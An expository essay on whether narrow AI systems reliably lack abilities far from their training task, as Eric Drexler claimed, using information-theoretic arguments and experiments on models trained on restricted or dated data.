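# Why narrow AI systems lack abilities far from their task, and whether the same can be said of general-purpose models

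## The claim and what "absent" can mean

Many AI systems do one thing, such as matching faces, picking chess moves, or translating text. Their developers seldom know in detail how they work, because the rules came from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Most people would still assume that a translation program cannot drive a car. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) turned that assumption into a general claim and used it in an argument about AI safety.

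Drexler makes the claim in section 9.3 of the report, which he wrote at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. The scope of a system's competencies "may be fuzzy", he writes, but "competencies far from a system's task focus" will be "reliably absent". For example, a vision system will lack the ability to prove theorems, and a language-translation system will lack the ability to guide a vehicle. By "fuzzy", he allows that a system can partly succeed at tasks related to the one it was trained on, so the claim applies only to tasks beyond those. He makes a parallel point about information. A system can infer more than it has been given, but only so much more, and nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language.

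Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, whereas much of the earlier writing had pictured a single agent with its own goals and every kind of ability. The forum LessWrong defines an AI service in his sense as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and computer hacking could each come from a substantially distinct system, and together the services could cover any range of tasks. In Section 9, Drexler argues that people can know the scope of a system's abilities even if nobody can work it out by looking inside the system. His reasons concern the information the system receives and the resources that unneeded abilities would take up.

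In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a forerunner to the report, Drexler (2015) imagined narrow systems that were still superintelligent, such as theorem provers and aircraft designers with no knowledge of language or politics. He was more hesitant there about the limits of what a system can do, writing that once it has seen samples of informal knowledge about the world, the extent of what it can infer "may be extraordinarily hard to judge".

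### How a system gets its abilities

The systems discussed here are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units that turn an input, coded as numbers, into an output. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and a large network has billions of them. Training adjusts these weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, explains. The network processes an example from its training data, and an algorithm measures the error in the output and changes the weights to reduce it. The rule for measuring the error is called the training objective. For a translation network, the data are sentences paired with their translations, and the objective rewards output close to the human version. The data and objective together determine the system's task focus, meaning the tasks on which training rewards success. A developer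 can inspect both, even when the weights mean nothing to a human reader. Developers can still misjudge the data, because large datasets often contain material that their compilers meant to exclude. Researchers call this contamination, or data leakage when the material gives the network information it isn't supposed to have in a later test, such as the answers.

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. The training data covers almost every subject, and predicting it well takes many skills, so a large language model can do many things that nobody trained it for separately. Users draw on these abilities by prompting, which means writing instructions or examples into the input without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Elicitation is the attempt to get the best performance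 a model can give, using prompts, tools or brief training.

General-purpose models learn from very broad data and can do many unrelated tasks. Large language models are the main example. Official definitions are a little broader. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts a system as general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks or if developers can adapt it to do so, and it classes self-driving cars as narrow. Including adaptable systems brings in some unexpected ones, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as general-purpose because developers can adapt models of this kind to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact.

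If "narrow" meant "not adaptable to other tasks", Drexler's claim that narrow systems lack distant abilities would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it. A narrow system therefore has to mean one trained for a single task or a small family of tasks, on data chosen for them, whether or not it can adapt to others.

To have a competence, a system must also do a kind of task clearly better than chance or than some trivial method. A "translator" that copied its input unchanged would get names and numbers right, but that wouldn't make it competent at translation. Drexler separates competence from the capacity to learn. The released version of an AI system can be fixed software that no longer learns, and on the most natural reading, his claim is about what that software can do. A system that lacks a competence might still gain it with a little more training, which is why "absent"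 can mean several things.

### Three grades of absence

Suppose somebody asks a chess network to translate. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network, MAIA-3, with 79 million parameters. The researchers trained it on games from the chess site Lichess to predict which move a human player would make, and it picks the right move 57.1% of the time. Its input is a code for the piece on each of the board's 64 squares, the seven previous positions and the two players' ratings. Its output is a score for each of the 4,096 pairings of a starting square with a destination square, extra scores for pawn promotions, and an estimate of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

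The weakest grade is absence in use, which means that no input through the system's normal interface brings the competence out. The chess network has no text box, but users could still encode a short English sentence as an arrangement of pieces. Each square can hold one of twelve pieces or none, so there are 13<sup>64</sup> ways to fill the board, or about 10<sup>71</sup>. The users could also agree to read the network's moves as letters, but the result would be gibberish instead of a Spanish translation. If they rigged the code so that the right letters came out, the author of the codebook would have done the translating. The competence is missing because nothing in the network relates English to Spanish, not because there is nowhere to type a sentence.

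A competence is latent when it fails to appear in ordinary use but a small change, such as a better prompt or brief training, brings it out. In the second grade of absence, the competence is not even latent. To test the chess network for this, an engineer would replace its first and last layers with new ones that accept and produce text, train it briefly on paired sentences, and look for passable translations. Finding any would be astonishing, because the network has never been trained on a word of either language. The test is more informative for language models, because a clumsy prompt can hide an ability that a good prompt reveals. Such an ability does not count as absent even in use, because users had only failed to elicit it.

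In the strongest grade, the system has no head start, so it needs as much training to learn the competence as an untrained system does. To test this, the engineer adds the same text layers to the trained chess network and to a copy with random weights, then trains both on the same sentence pairs. If both need equally many pairs to reach a given quality, the chess training contributed nothing. The chess network might not meet this grade. Chess taught it no vocabulary, but its weights may have become useful in some general way, for instance in relating distant parts of an input to one another, so the engineer has to measure this. The untrained copy is also a useful control for the second grade. If it learns the skill just as fast, the brief training created the skill rather than uncovering it.

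Which grade of absence matters depends on what access people have to the model. Absence in use may be enough for a company that lets the public reach its model only through a website. But if a company publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, so the company has to consider latent abilities.

Researchers do not all draw the lines in the same places. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, call a capability present when a model's average score stays significantly above a baseline:

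$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim \mathcal{P}}\,[\,m(\mathcal{M}; q, p)\,] \ge \tau$$

Here *m* is the score of the model *M* on a question *q* with a prompt *p*, the average covers a range of questions and prompts, and *τ* is the baseline. The result must also hold when the wording changes slightly. They call a capability latent if prompting or steering (altering the model's internal activity while it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. By this definition, an ability that appears after ten minutes of fine-tuning is absent, even though it would count as latent in the wider sense.

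Steering alone, with no training, raised the accuracy of a small language model, Qwen1.5-7B, on a mathematics test from 8.0% to 20.1% by adding a pattern taken from a larger related model to its internal activity. The averaging over prompts is a bigger problem for Drexler's claim. A model that translated well after one peculiar prompt and failed after all others would lack the capability by this formula, but it would be wrong to call the ability reliably absent. An average is suitable for judging how useful a model is, but ruling out an ability requires looking at the best case.

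### How far is "far"

Drexler's passage gives no measure of distance. A workable reading is that a competence is distant from a system's task focus when the two share little knowledge, few sub-skills and no input or output format, all of which are matters of degree.

A translation experiment at Google is an example of a near case. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained single networks on several language pairs, with a marker at the start of each input to name the target language. One network learned to translate in both directions between English and Portuguese and between English and Spanish, but never saw a Portuguese sentence paired with a Spanish one. When they had it translate Portuguese to Spanish, it scored 24.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations (higher is better), compared with 31.50 for a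 network trained on that pair. After further training on about a tenth as much Portuguese-Spanish data as the dedicated network had received, it scored 31.77.

So the network could already partly translate Portuguese into Spanish, and a little extra training supplied the rest. This is unsurprising, because it had already practised reading Portuguese and writing Spanish in the same format. The same work gives an idea of how large a head start can be. A network that had learned Belarusian and Russian only through English scored 56.53 from Belarusian to Russian. Extra training on direct Belarusian-Russian pairs, for 3% of the original training time, raised the score to 78.63, most of the way to the 82.50 of a network that had direct pairs from the beginning.

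Even among translation tasks, performance falls with distance. One of their networks scored 9.14 on Spanish to Japanese, another pair it had not been trained on, which is about half the 18.00 they got by translating through English. This method works only between languages that the network has been trained on separately, so it doesn't help with an entirely new language.

Driving a car is far from a translation system's task. It requires turning camera images into steering and braking commands, judging distances and anticipating other drivers, none of which the system has practised. The knowledge involved is less remote, because many texts describe roads and traffic. Drexler himself insists that a good translator should know a great deal about the world, since sports reports and technical manuals are hard to translate without it. Such a system might translate a sentence about braking on ice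 perfectly but have no means of operating a car's brakes. Drexler holds that its task is still narrow because it only maps one string of text to another.

Format is the least reliable ingredient of distance because engineers can change it easily, by fitting new layers as in the chess example or by describing a road scene in words. A difference in format alone may be enough to make an ability absent in use, but it is little evidence of whether the ability is latent. The scale also has no point at which near becomes far. If "far" came to mean "wherever the ability turned out to be missing", the claim could never fail, so a fair test has to fix the distance before anyone looks at the result.

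### The model and the product

The word "system" is also ambiguous. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the ChatGPT app an AI system and GPT-4, its core engine, an AI model. A company may put standing instructions, filters and links to other software between the model and the user. A narrow product is a service offered for one task, whatever model it runs on, so it need not contain a narrow system in the sense of something trained for one task.

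When Drexler wrote about translation, he had in mind Google's translation networks, which learned from paired sentences, so the product and the model had much the same scope. A company can now offer translation by sending each request to a general-purpose model with an instruction to translate. Drexler's framework treats the two services alike because it describes a service by what it does and deliberately leaves out how it works. This is sound practice in software engineering, but it is less helpful for deciding which abilities are absent. If the second service does not write a computer program when asked, the cause may be an instruction or a filter, and the model may still be able to program.

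A general-purpose language model can predict human chess moves about as well as some chess networks, while a chess network cannot translate text. In a comparison by Monroe and colleagues, GPT-3.5, a language model with 175 billion parameters, predicted human moves with 53.7% accuracy. That was lower than MAIA-3 but higher than the 52.0% of MAIA-2, an earlier network built only to predict human moves. However, GPT-3.5 was given the preceding moves and MAIA-2 was not.

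The first question is whether Drexler's claim holds for narrow systems and, if so, at which grade of absence. The second is whether it carries over to general-purpose models, which led Drexler to reassess his own report in 2023. Their training data is so broad that it is hard to say which tasks are far from it.

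## The theoretical case for absence

Drexler gives two reasons to expect a narrow system to lack abilities far from its task. The system never received the information those abilities need, and the abilities would use up resources without helping with the task. Two other reasons play little part in his report. A complicated skill is very unlikely to arise by accident, and a system built for one task may have no way to express another skill, or no time to carry it out. These four arguments fail in different circumstances, and they do not all support the same degree of absence.

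### Information the system never received

According to Drexler, information that is absent from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will also be absent from its algorithms, internal state and outputs. In 2015, he illustrated this with vocabulary. A system can't guess the words of a language from sources that don't contain it, because it would have no reason to produce an English dictionary rather than a Chinese or Klingon one. He thought the same was true of most of biology, and even of the parts of chemistry that depend on the mass of the electron. These facts could have been otherwise, so a system can only get them from its data.

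Information theory makes this exact. It measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Let *V* be some fact about the world, let *D* be everything that goes into a system, and let *V̂* be the system's answer when somebody asks about *V*. The mutual information *I*(*V*; *D*) is the number of bits that *D* reveals about *V* on average. Since the answer can depend on the fact only by way of *D*, a rule called the data processing inequality applies:

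$$I(V;\hat V) \le I(V;D)$$

The system's answer cannot contain more information about *V* than *D* does, however the system processes *D*. *D* must include every input, so if engineers start from weights that somebody else has trained, *D* also includes whatever those weights contain.

A second rule, Fano's inequality, turns bits into a limit on success. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give it as a minimum rate of error. For *M* equally likely answers and *I* bits of relevant information, it is equivalent to

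$$P(\text{success}) \le \frac{I+1}{\log_2 M}$$

The denominator is the number of bits needed to settle the question, and the numerator is the number the data provide plus one bit of slack. Suppose that a question has 2<sup>20</sup> possible answers, or about a million, and that the system's data provide 2 bits of information about the answer on average. The system will then be right at most (2 + 1)/20 = 15% of the time, whatever its size or design. It could come fairly close to that limit if the data revealed the whole answer one time in ten and nothing otherwise, which also averages 2 bits. It would then be right about 10% of the time. If the data instead ruled out three-quarters of the answers every time, about 260,000 would remain and the system would almost never be right.

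The chess network MAIA-3 has no information about Spanish vocabulary. Suppose engineers give it 1,000 English words and their Spanish equivalents in random order, coding each word as an arbitrary number so that similar spellings provide no clues. Matching them all correctly takes about 8,500 bits of information, and chess games supply none of it. Whatever pairing the network produces will get one word right on average, the same as a random shuffle. No prompt could change that, and brief training would help only by supplying the missing bits. An untrained network would need the same 8,500 bits, so training on chess gives no advantage in learning these facts.

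A model that lacks the facts for a task might still have a head start on using them once it has them. In experiments on 18 language models, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, separated knowing the facts from being able to use them. They fine-tuned each model on a range of tasks, then replaced the change it had learned with the average of that change, so that every input got the same shift in the model's internal activity. On simple rules that the models could already follow, such as copying the input or returning its last word, this constant shift kept 92% of the gain from fine-tuning. It kept only 74% on a letter cipher and a lookup table, whose arbitrary rules the models could have learned only from the fine-tuning data. The original model could already use a lookup table but had to learn its contents from fine-tuning, so a model can be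 well prepared for a task and still lack every fact that the task depends on.

Fano's bound does not limit deduction, however. The axioms of arithmetic fit on a page, and they determine which statements follow from them. Once a system has the axioms, the question "does this follow?" has only one possible answer, so *M* is 1 and the bound imposes no limit. The system still needs to do the computation to derive a theorem, but information theory does not measure that work.

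AlphaZero shows how much a program can learn through computation alone. It started with the rules of chess and no human games, and became better than any human player by playing against itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules and the learning algorithm are both short, yet the trained network holds megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. By the data processing inequality, hardly any of this is new information. In 2015, Drexler similarly expected that a system stripped of all unnecessary knowledge would still retain the formal sciences, such as mathematics, logic and statistics.

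His two examples from 2019 therefore need different explanations. A translation system lacks facts about how a particular car responds to its steering, and it cannot deduce them. A vision system could in principle derive theorems from very little, so if it can't prove any, the reason must be something other than missing facts.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that takes account of limited computing power. It starts with the program that describes the data *X* most compactly:

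$$P^\ast=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb E\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\},\qquad S_T(X)=|P^\ast|$$

Here |*P*| is the length of a program in bits, and the second term is the number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. Each program must run within a time limit *T*. The length of the best program, *S<sub>T</sub>*, is the "epiplexity" of the data, which is the amount of structure that a learner with that much computing power can extract.

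To see how this differs from ordinary information, Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 cells, each on or off, and updated them 48 times by a fixed rule in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. They then trained language models to predict the last row from the first, comparing three equally short rules. With the first rule, there was little to learn, and the models quickly predicted perfectly. With the second, the last row looked random and the models made no progress. With the third, the models kept improving throughout training and learned a large amount of structure.

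In another of their experiments, the models learned a skill that the process behind the data had never used. The process generated sequences of symbols from a complete table of probabilities, but the models saw the table with parts missing. To predict the sequences well, they learned to estimate the missing entries from the symbols that had appeared so far.

Taken literally, "what is missing from the inputs is missing from the system" is therefore too strong a claim about skills. But all of these skills served the training objective. AlphaZero became good at chess because its training rewarded winning, and the models estimated the missing entries because that improved their predictions. To show that a vision system can't prove theorems, one has to argue from what its training rewards.

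### What training rewards and what it costs

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the training examples, which is called the loss. An ability that does not affect the network's output on any of those examples does not affect the loss, so training does not push the weights towards it. For example, being able to prove that there are infinitely many primes would not lower the loss of a network trained to sort photographs of animals.

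Drexler goes further and argues that optimisation will drive out abilities that don't serve the task. He writes that a competitive race car cannot carry a load of passengers. In the same way, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, because off-task abilities use up resources. He was answering a common worry that stronger optimisation would make AI systems more broadly capable and so more dangerous. He expected it to make them narrower when the task is bounded and resources are limited.

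The argument is easier to examine as a formula. Suppose that developers minimise

$$L+\lambda C$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the cost of the system in memory or computing time, and *λ* is the weight they give to cost. An ability that costs *c* and lowers the loss by Δ*L* is worth keeping only if

$$\Delta L > \lambda c$$

A wholly irrelevant ability has Δ*L* = 0, so any positive *λ* counts against it if it uses any computation. Drexler adds that *λ* need not reflect the market price of computing. Developers could set it higher to exclude abilities they do not want the system to have. They could also train the system with access to an efficient outside tool, such as a model of physics. He expects that, under enough pressure, the system would not develop its own equivalent.

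Ordinary training penalises complexity to some extent, even when developers don't intend it as a safety measure. They commonly use weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, so a weight tends to stay large only if it helps the network fit the data. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a connection between the size of the weights and the length of computer programs. A function's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. For networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with limited precision, the smallest total weight that can compute the function grows in proportion to *K*/log<sub>2</sub>*K*. Keeping the weights small therefore favours functions with short programs. However, the theorem is about the best possible solution, and training may find a worse one that includes a lot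 of unnecessary computation.

The amount of training data also affects the price. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the predictor *p* that minimises

$$\text{(bits to describe } p) + N\times(\text{excess bits per example})$$

where *N* is the number of training examples. Dividing by *N* gives the earlier formula with *λ* = 1/*N*, so more data makes complexity cheaper. To test this, they trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was small or large. The colour of the digit was a simple but unreliable clue, its shape was better but more complex, and every image also carried a watermark, which could be highly predictive but took a lot of memorising. As the researchers increased the amount of data, the networks switched from simpler clues to more complex ones in the way the formula predicted.

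The formula separates slightly useful abilities from useless ones. If an ability takes a million bits to describe and saves a thousandth of a bit per example, the savings match the length of the description after a billion examples. An ability that saves nothing never makes up for the bits needed to describe it, however much data there is. Some knowledge of traffic helps a translation system translate driving manuals, so with enough data the system should acquire it. Knowing how far to turn a steering wheel to stay in lane, given an image of the road, would hardly ever change which word the system should write.

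The comparison with race cars is misleading in one respect, because an extra seat slows a car on every lap but an irrelevant ability need not slow a neural network. Designers usually fix a network's size in advance, and its connections take up the same memory and time whether or not they are used. If the network has capacity to spare and *λ* is close to zero, there is no pressure to remove an irrelevant ability. This only slightly weakens Drexler's conclusion when training starts from random weights, because nothing builds the ability either. It weakens the conclusion much more when developers specialise a general-purpose model, because the distant abilities are there from the start and the conclusion holds only if something removes them.

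Drexler writes that a system might perform unknown tasks, but that these will not be "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". This wording leaves room for another exception, for irrelevant abilities that require few resources. If translation already needed most of the parts of some other skill, the cost *c* of the rest could be tiny. Both sides of the inequality would then be small, and whether the system had the skill would depend partly on chance.

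### How likely a skill is to appear by accident

Suppose that the shortest description of a skill takes *K* bits, and that training makes its choices without any regard to that skill. The probability of getting all *K* bits right by accident is about

$$P\approx 2^{-K}$$

For *K* = 100 bits, about a dozen characters of plain text, that is roughly one in 10<sup>30</sup>. For a skill that takes a one-kilobyte program, it is about one in 10<sup>2,400</sup>. Software that could drive a car or search for proofs would be far longer.

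But unlike a string of random bits, a network can compute the same function with many different settings of its weights. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) was the first work to show that this heavily favours simple functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gives the example of a very simple network with seven yes-or-no inputs. The inputs can occur in 128 combinations, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> ways of assigning a yes or a no to each combination. If all were equally likely, nobody would ever see a particular one by chance. But among the functions that answer yes to exactly half of the combinations, the ones the network computed most often with random weights were the seven that copy one of the inputs.

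The bias toward simple functions helps simple skills arise by accident but does not help complicated ones. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) explains that the chance of a random network computing a given function falls exponentially as the function becomes more complex. The estimate 2<sup>−*K*</sup> already allows for the bias, since it gives functions with short descriptions a much better chance than those with long ones. A network is therefore likely to acquire a rule such as "copy the third input" by accident, but unlikely to acquire the ability to prove theorems that way.

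The choice of description language causes more trouble. In the experiments on random networks, researchers estimated *K* with a file-compression algorithm. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) disputes that this estimate is a proxy for a universal measure of simplicity, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats the choice of language as part of a learner's bias. A skill that takes a long program in Python might need only a small adjustment in a network whose layers already perform most of the required computation. The relevant number is then the length of the skill's description given everything the network has already learned, which may be very small for a related skill. This is why Google's network could already partly translate Portuguese into Spanish.

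Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers to all the weights of a trained language model and measured the share of these variants that scored higher than the original on a task. Such guessing is hopeless with untrained networks. Among the Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of successful guesses rose steadily with size. The variants were also specialized, so a change that helped with mathematics often made a model worse at something else. Picking the best variants and taking a vote among their answers raised the accuracy of one Llama model on an arithmetic puzzle from 10.8% to 63.6%.

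Gan and Isola's random changes seem to have brought out abilities the model already had, so they do not refute the argument from chance. Gan and Isola concluded that large trained models are surrounded by specialists that differ from them only slightly in their weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. It reproduced the gains without changing the weights, by adding a fixed random bias to the model's output scores, which makes some words a little more likely throughout. With the same selection and voting, this raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 63.3% to 81.3%, while changing the weights raised it to 74.7%. Because a bias towards certain words cannot contain any mathematics, the model must already have been able to reach many of the right answers, and the variants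 and voting brought them out. Gan and Isola also attributed part of their gains to better formatting.

Broad training, not luck, therefore produced most of what these skills require. Experiments by Gröger and colleagues suggest how little can be left to add. The researchers directly trained one constant push for each layer, about 40,000 numbers in total for a model with about 1.5 billion weights. Across 17 tasks, these pushes raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, which matched a standard method of fine-tuning.

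For narrow networks, the most relevant evidence is a toy experiment by Gan and Isola. They trained small networks to continue a curve from its first part. One network learned from six kinds of curve, including sine waves, straight lines and square waves, and another learned only from straight lines. They made 1,000 random variants of each. Variants of the broadly trained network continued a test curve in many ways, resembling the kinds of curve it had learned from. Variants of the straight-line network differed very little. The main test curve was a straight line, so the experiment does not directly measure distant skills, but it fits the idea that small accidental changes to a narrow network mostly leave its behavior the same.

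### What the outputs and the computing time allow

Even if a narrow system had a skill far from its task, its output format might leave it no way to use that skill. A driving system outputs steering angles and braking forces, and a translation system outputs words. The chess model MAIA-3 chooses among 4,096 pairs of squares, so each choice carries at most 12 bits. If the network held a 150-character proof, it would need about 100 positions to spell it out. Drexler suggested in 2015 that developers could deliberately narrow a system in this way, by having it accept and return only certain kinds of content, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications.

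The amount of computation per output sets a more serious limit. A typical network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it does about the same amount of work on a hard question as on an easy one. Searching for a proof may take millions of steps, each depending on the last. Musat notes that networks with bounded depth or memory cannot carry out every computation that an ordinary computer can. Running the same layers in a loop removes the limit if the network also has enough memory, and so does letting a language model write down intermediate steps and read them back. A vision network that labels a picture in a single pass does neither. A translation network that writes one word at a time does feed its own output back in, but it is trained to write a translation rather than intermediate steps.

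Finzi and colleagues found that being able to write out intermediate steps also affects what a network learns. They trained networks on the row-updating rule that had kept the language models improving. Networks that had to give the last row directly learned increasingly elaborate shortcuts, such as recognising patterns that travel along the row and predicting what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, networks that could write out the rows in between did better with a much simpler solution, probably applying the rule one step at a time.

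Of the four arguments, this one is the weakest evidence about what a network contains. People can agree to read the network's outputs differently, replace its last layers, or write a program that calls it thousands of times and records the results. The argument therefore supports little more than the claim that an ability is absent when the network is used through its designed interface. However, reinterpreting an output doesn't add layers to the network. If the surrounding program searches for a proof without any useful help from the network, the program is proving the theorem, just as whoever wrote the codebook was doing the translating in the earlier example.

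### When theory predicts a distant ability

By the same reasoning, a distant ability should appear in some cases, such as when the distant task uses parts that the system's own task needed. The ability then requires little beyond those parts, so chance would have to supply only a few bits. Finzi and colleagues found a modest example in chess. They trained some models on game records that listed the moves and then the final position, and others on the same records with the position first. The second order is harder because a model has to work out how the position could have arisen. After fine-tuning, the models trained on that order were better at judging which player was ahead, a task that neither group had practised in its initial training.

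How far such transfer reaches seems to depend heavily on the data. Training on text has helped with robot control, formal theorem proving and forecasting, while training on images has brought no comparably broad benefit. Finzi and colleagues estimated the learnable structure in equal amounts of text, chess games and small images. The text had the most and the images had the least, with unpredictable detail making up over 99% of the information in the images. This suggests that surprising abilities are more likely in a translation system than in a vision system. But the method measures only the amount of structure, and the researchers stress that it can't be used to predict which other tasks the structure will help with.

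The argument from information fails if the system received more information than its developers intended. The training data can contain stray material, or the system can include a component trained on more than the task requires. If a company builds a translation service on a general-purpose model, everything that model learned from belongs to *D*, including any computer programs, proofs and chess games. As early as 2019, Drexler observed that translation systems were learning from open-ended collections of text. Nobody had chosen those collections to exclude other subjects, so the translation example was never as clear as the vision one.

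The most far-reaching exception is an objective that rewards nearly every ability. Predicting all text does this, because almost any ability helps to predict some text. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a model that reads a murder mystery up to the point where the detective names the culprit. To predict the name, the model has to work out who did it. The author may have picked the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards, and so never had to solve the case.

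Training data on this scale also makes the penalty for complexity very small. By the formula from Marty and colleagues, an ability that saves an average of a millionth of a bit per word over ten trillion words justifies up to ten million bits of description, which is more than a megabyte. A model trained this way has no off-task abilities in Drexler's sense, apart from those that hardly any text requires. In theory, it would still lack facts that its data do not contain and skills that need more computation than it can perform before it answers.

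## Experiments with models trained on restricted data

Researchers can test whether missing data leads to missing abilities by controlling what goes into a model's training and then testing the model on something it never saw. Nearly all such experiments use language models, because text is easy to sort by date, language or subject. These models learn from very broad text with one subject or type of material removed, and what is removed is usually related to what remains, as medicine is to biology. They are therefore not narrow systems, and are a poor match for Drexler's vision system that cannot prove theorems. They are still a demanding test for factual knowledge. If a model can't work out missing medical facts from the biology it has learned, it has even less chance in a field where it has learned nothing related. The same reasoning doesn't extend to theorem proving, which depends much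 less on facts.

### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a language model trained only on English text published before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments) from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States, but it also predates the digital computer, so the data should contain no computer programs. For comparison, they built a "modern twin" with the same design and trained it with the same amount of computation on web text, which includes plenty of code.

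They then gave pairs of vintage and modern models of various sizes HumanEval, a test that asks for short functions in the programming language Python. Each prompt included several other Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. The vintage models still did far worse than the modern ones, although their scores rose slowly and steadily with scale. Their correct answers were all either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to one of the examples.

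The most impressive answer involved a simple cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the decoding function. The model copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Perhaps it does, but copying an example and changing one character is close to trivial, and with 100 attempts the model could easily have made the right change by luck.

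So even a helpful prompt did not bring out a general ability to program. The test involved no further training, so it does not show how quickly a vintage model could learn. Such a model would probably learn much faster than an untrained network, because talkie performed about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues plan to train much larger models on more than a trillion tokens of historical text, which should show whether the slow improvement at programming continues.

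In a post also called *Introducing talkie*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking the model for a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a modern file format in which a picture is written as code. The model's reply was fluent but showed no knowledge of the format. It said that such a picture "was generated in 1860" and described the pelican perched on the saddle.

Talkie also did worse than its twin on tests of general knowledge. About half the gap disappeared when Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. They suspect much of the rest comes from differences in subject matter and errors in transcription, since software had to read all the text from scanned pages. In a separate experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple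 automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Poor data could therefore explain some of talkie's trouble with Python, but probably not most of it, given how well it did on language and numeracy.

Another way to find the limit of a model's knowledge is to measure how badly it predicts a text, in bits per byte. Levine and colleagues did this with nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Talkie predicted the descriptions less well for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the difficulty levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models on text from before and after their cutoffs. Talkie needed 1.14 bits per byte for the earlier text and 1.61 for the later, an increase of 41%. Llama 3.1, a modern model with a cutoff in 2023, had an increase of 42%, so its knowledge has much the same kind of limit at its own cutoff.

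Some information from after the cutoff date got into talkie's training data. When Levine and colleagues asked who was president in 1936, a version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his laws, with some of the dates wrong. The 13-billion-parameter model also knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The researchers had already used a classifier to remove documents containing anachronistic phrases, but libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a document, and old books can carry modern introductions and footnotes. Newer AI transcription tools make fewer reading errors but tend to insert modern facts. Training talkie to hold a conversation also introduced modern influence, because the researchers used one of Anthropic's Claude models to grade its answers. After this training, an earlier version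 answered in listicles.

Leakage of this kind can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks, but it is hard to see how it could hide a real one. Talkie's failure at programming is therefore more informative than a success would have been. Leakage also matters to economists and other forecasters, because testing a forecasting method on past events is pointless if the model has already seen the outcome. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, mentions several families of models built to avoid this problem, including one with a separate version for every year from 1999 to 2024.

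### Stray data behind surprising abilities

Even before researchers began building vintage models, leakage had explained some abilities that models did not seem to have been trained for. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) describe the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its developers trained it on English documents, but it could produce some basic French with the right prompt because those documents contained scraps of French, such as a quotation in the middle of a sentence.

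Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language detector over six collections of text used to train "English" models. Less than 1% of each collection was in other languages, but the collections were so large that this amounted to as many as 406 million tokens in one of them. They then took models trained on these collections and tested them in about fifty languages. T5, a supposedly English model, labelled parts of speech in German and Portuguese better than a model that Google had deliberately trained on many languages.

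For another English model, RoBERTa, the score in a language correlated strongly with how much of that language was in its training data, at about 0.6 to 0.7. The correlation with how closely the language resembled English was weaker, at about 0.3. Blevins and Zettlemoyer concluded that "no model is truly monolingual when pretrained at scale". These correlations don't prove that the foreign text produced the ability, though. The obvious test was to train a model on purely English text, but Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubted that anyone could remove all the foreign text from a collection that size.

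PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, translated well even though its developers had not deliberately given it any translations to learn from. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched its training data and found more than 30 million pairs of sentences that were translations of each other, covering English and 44 other languages. Only 0.34% of the passages in the data contained such a pair. The researchers also tried removing most of these translations from the data.

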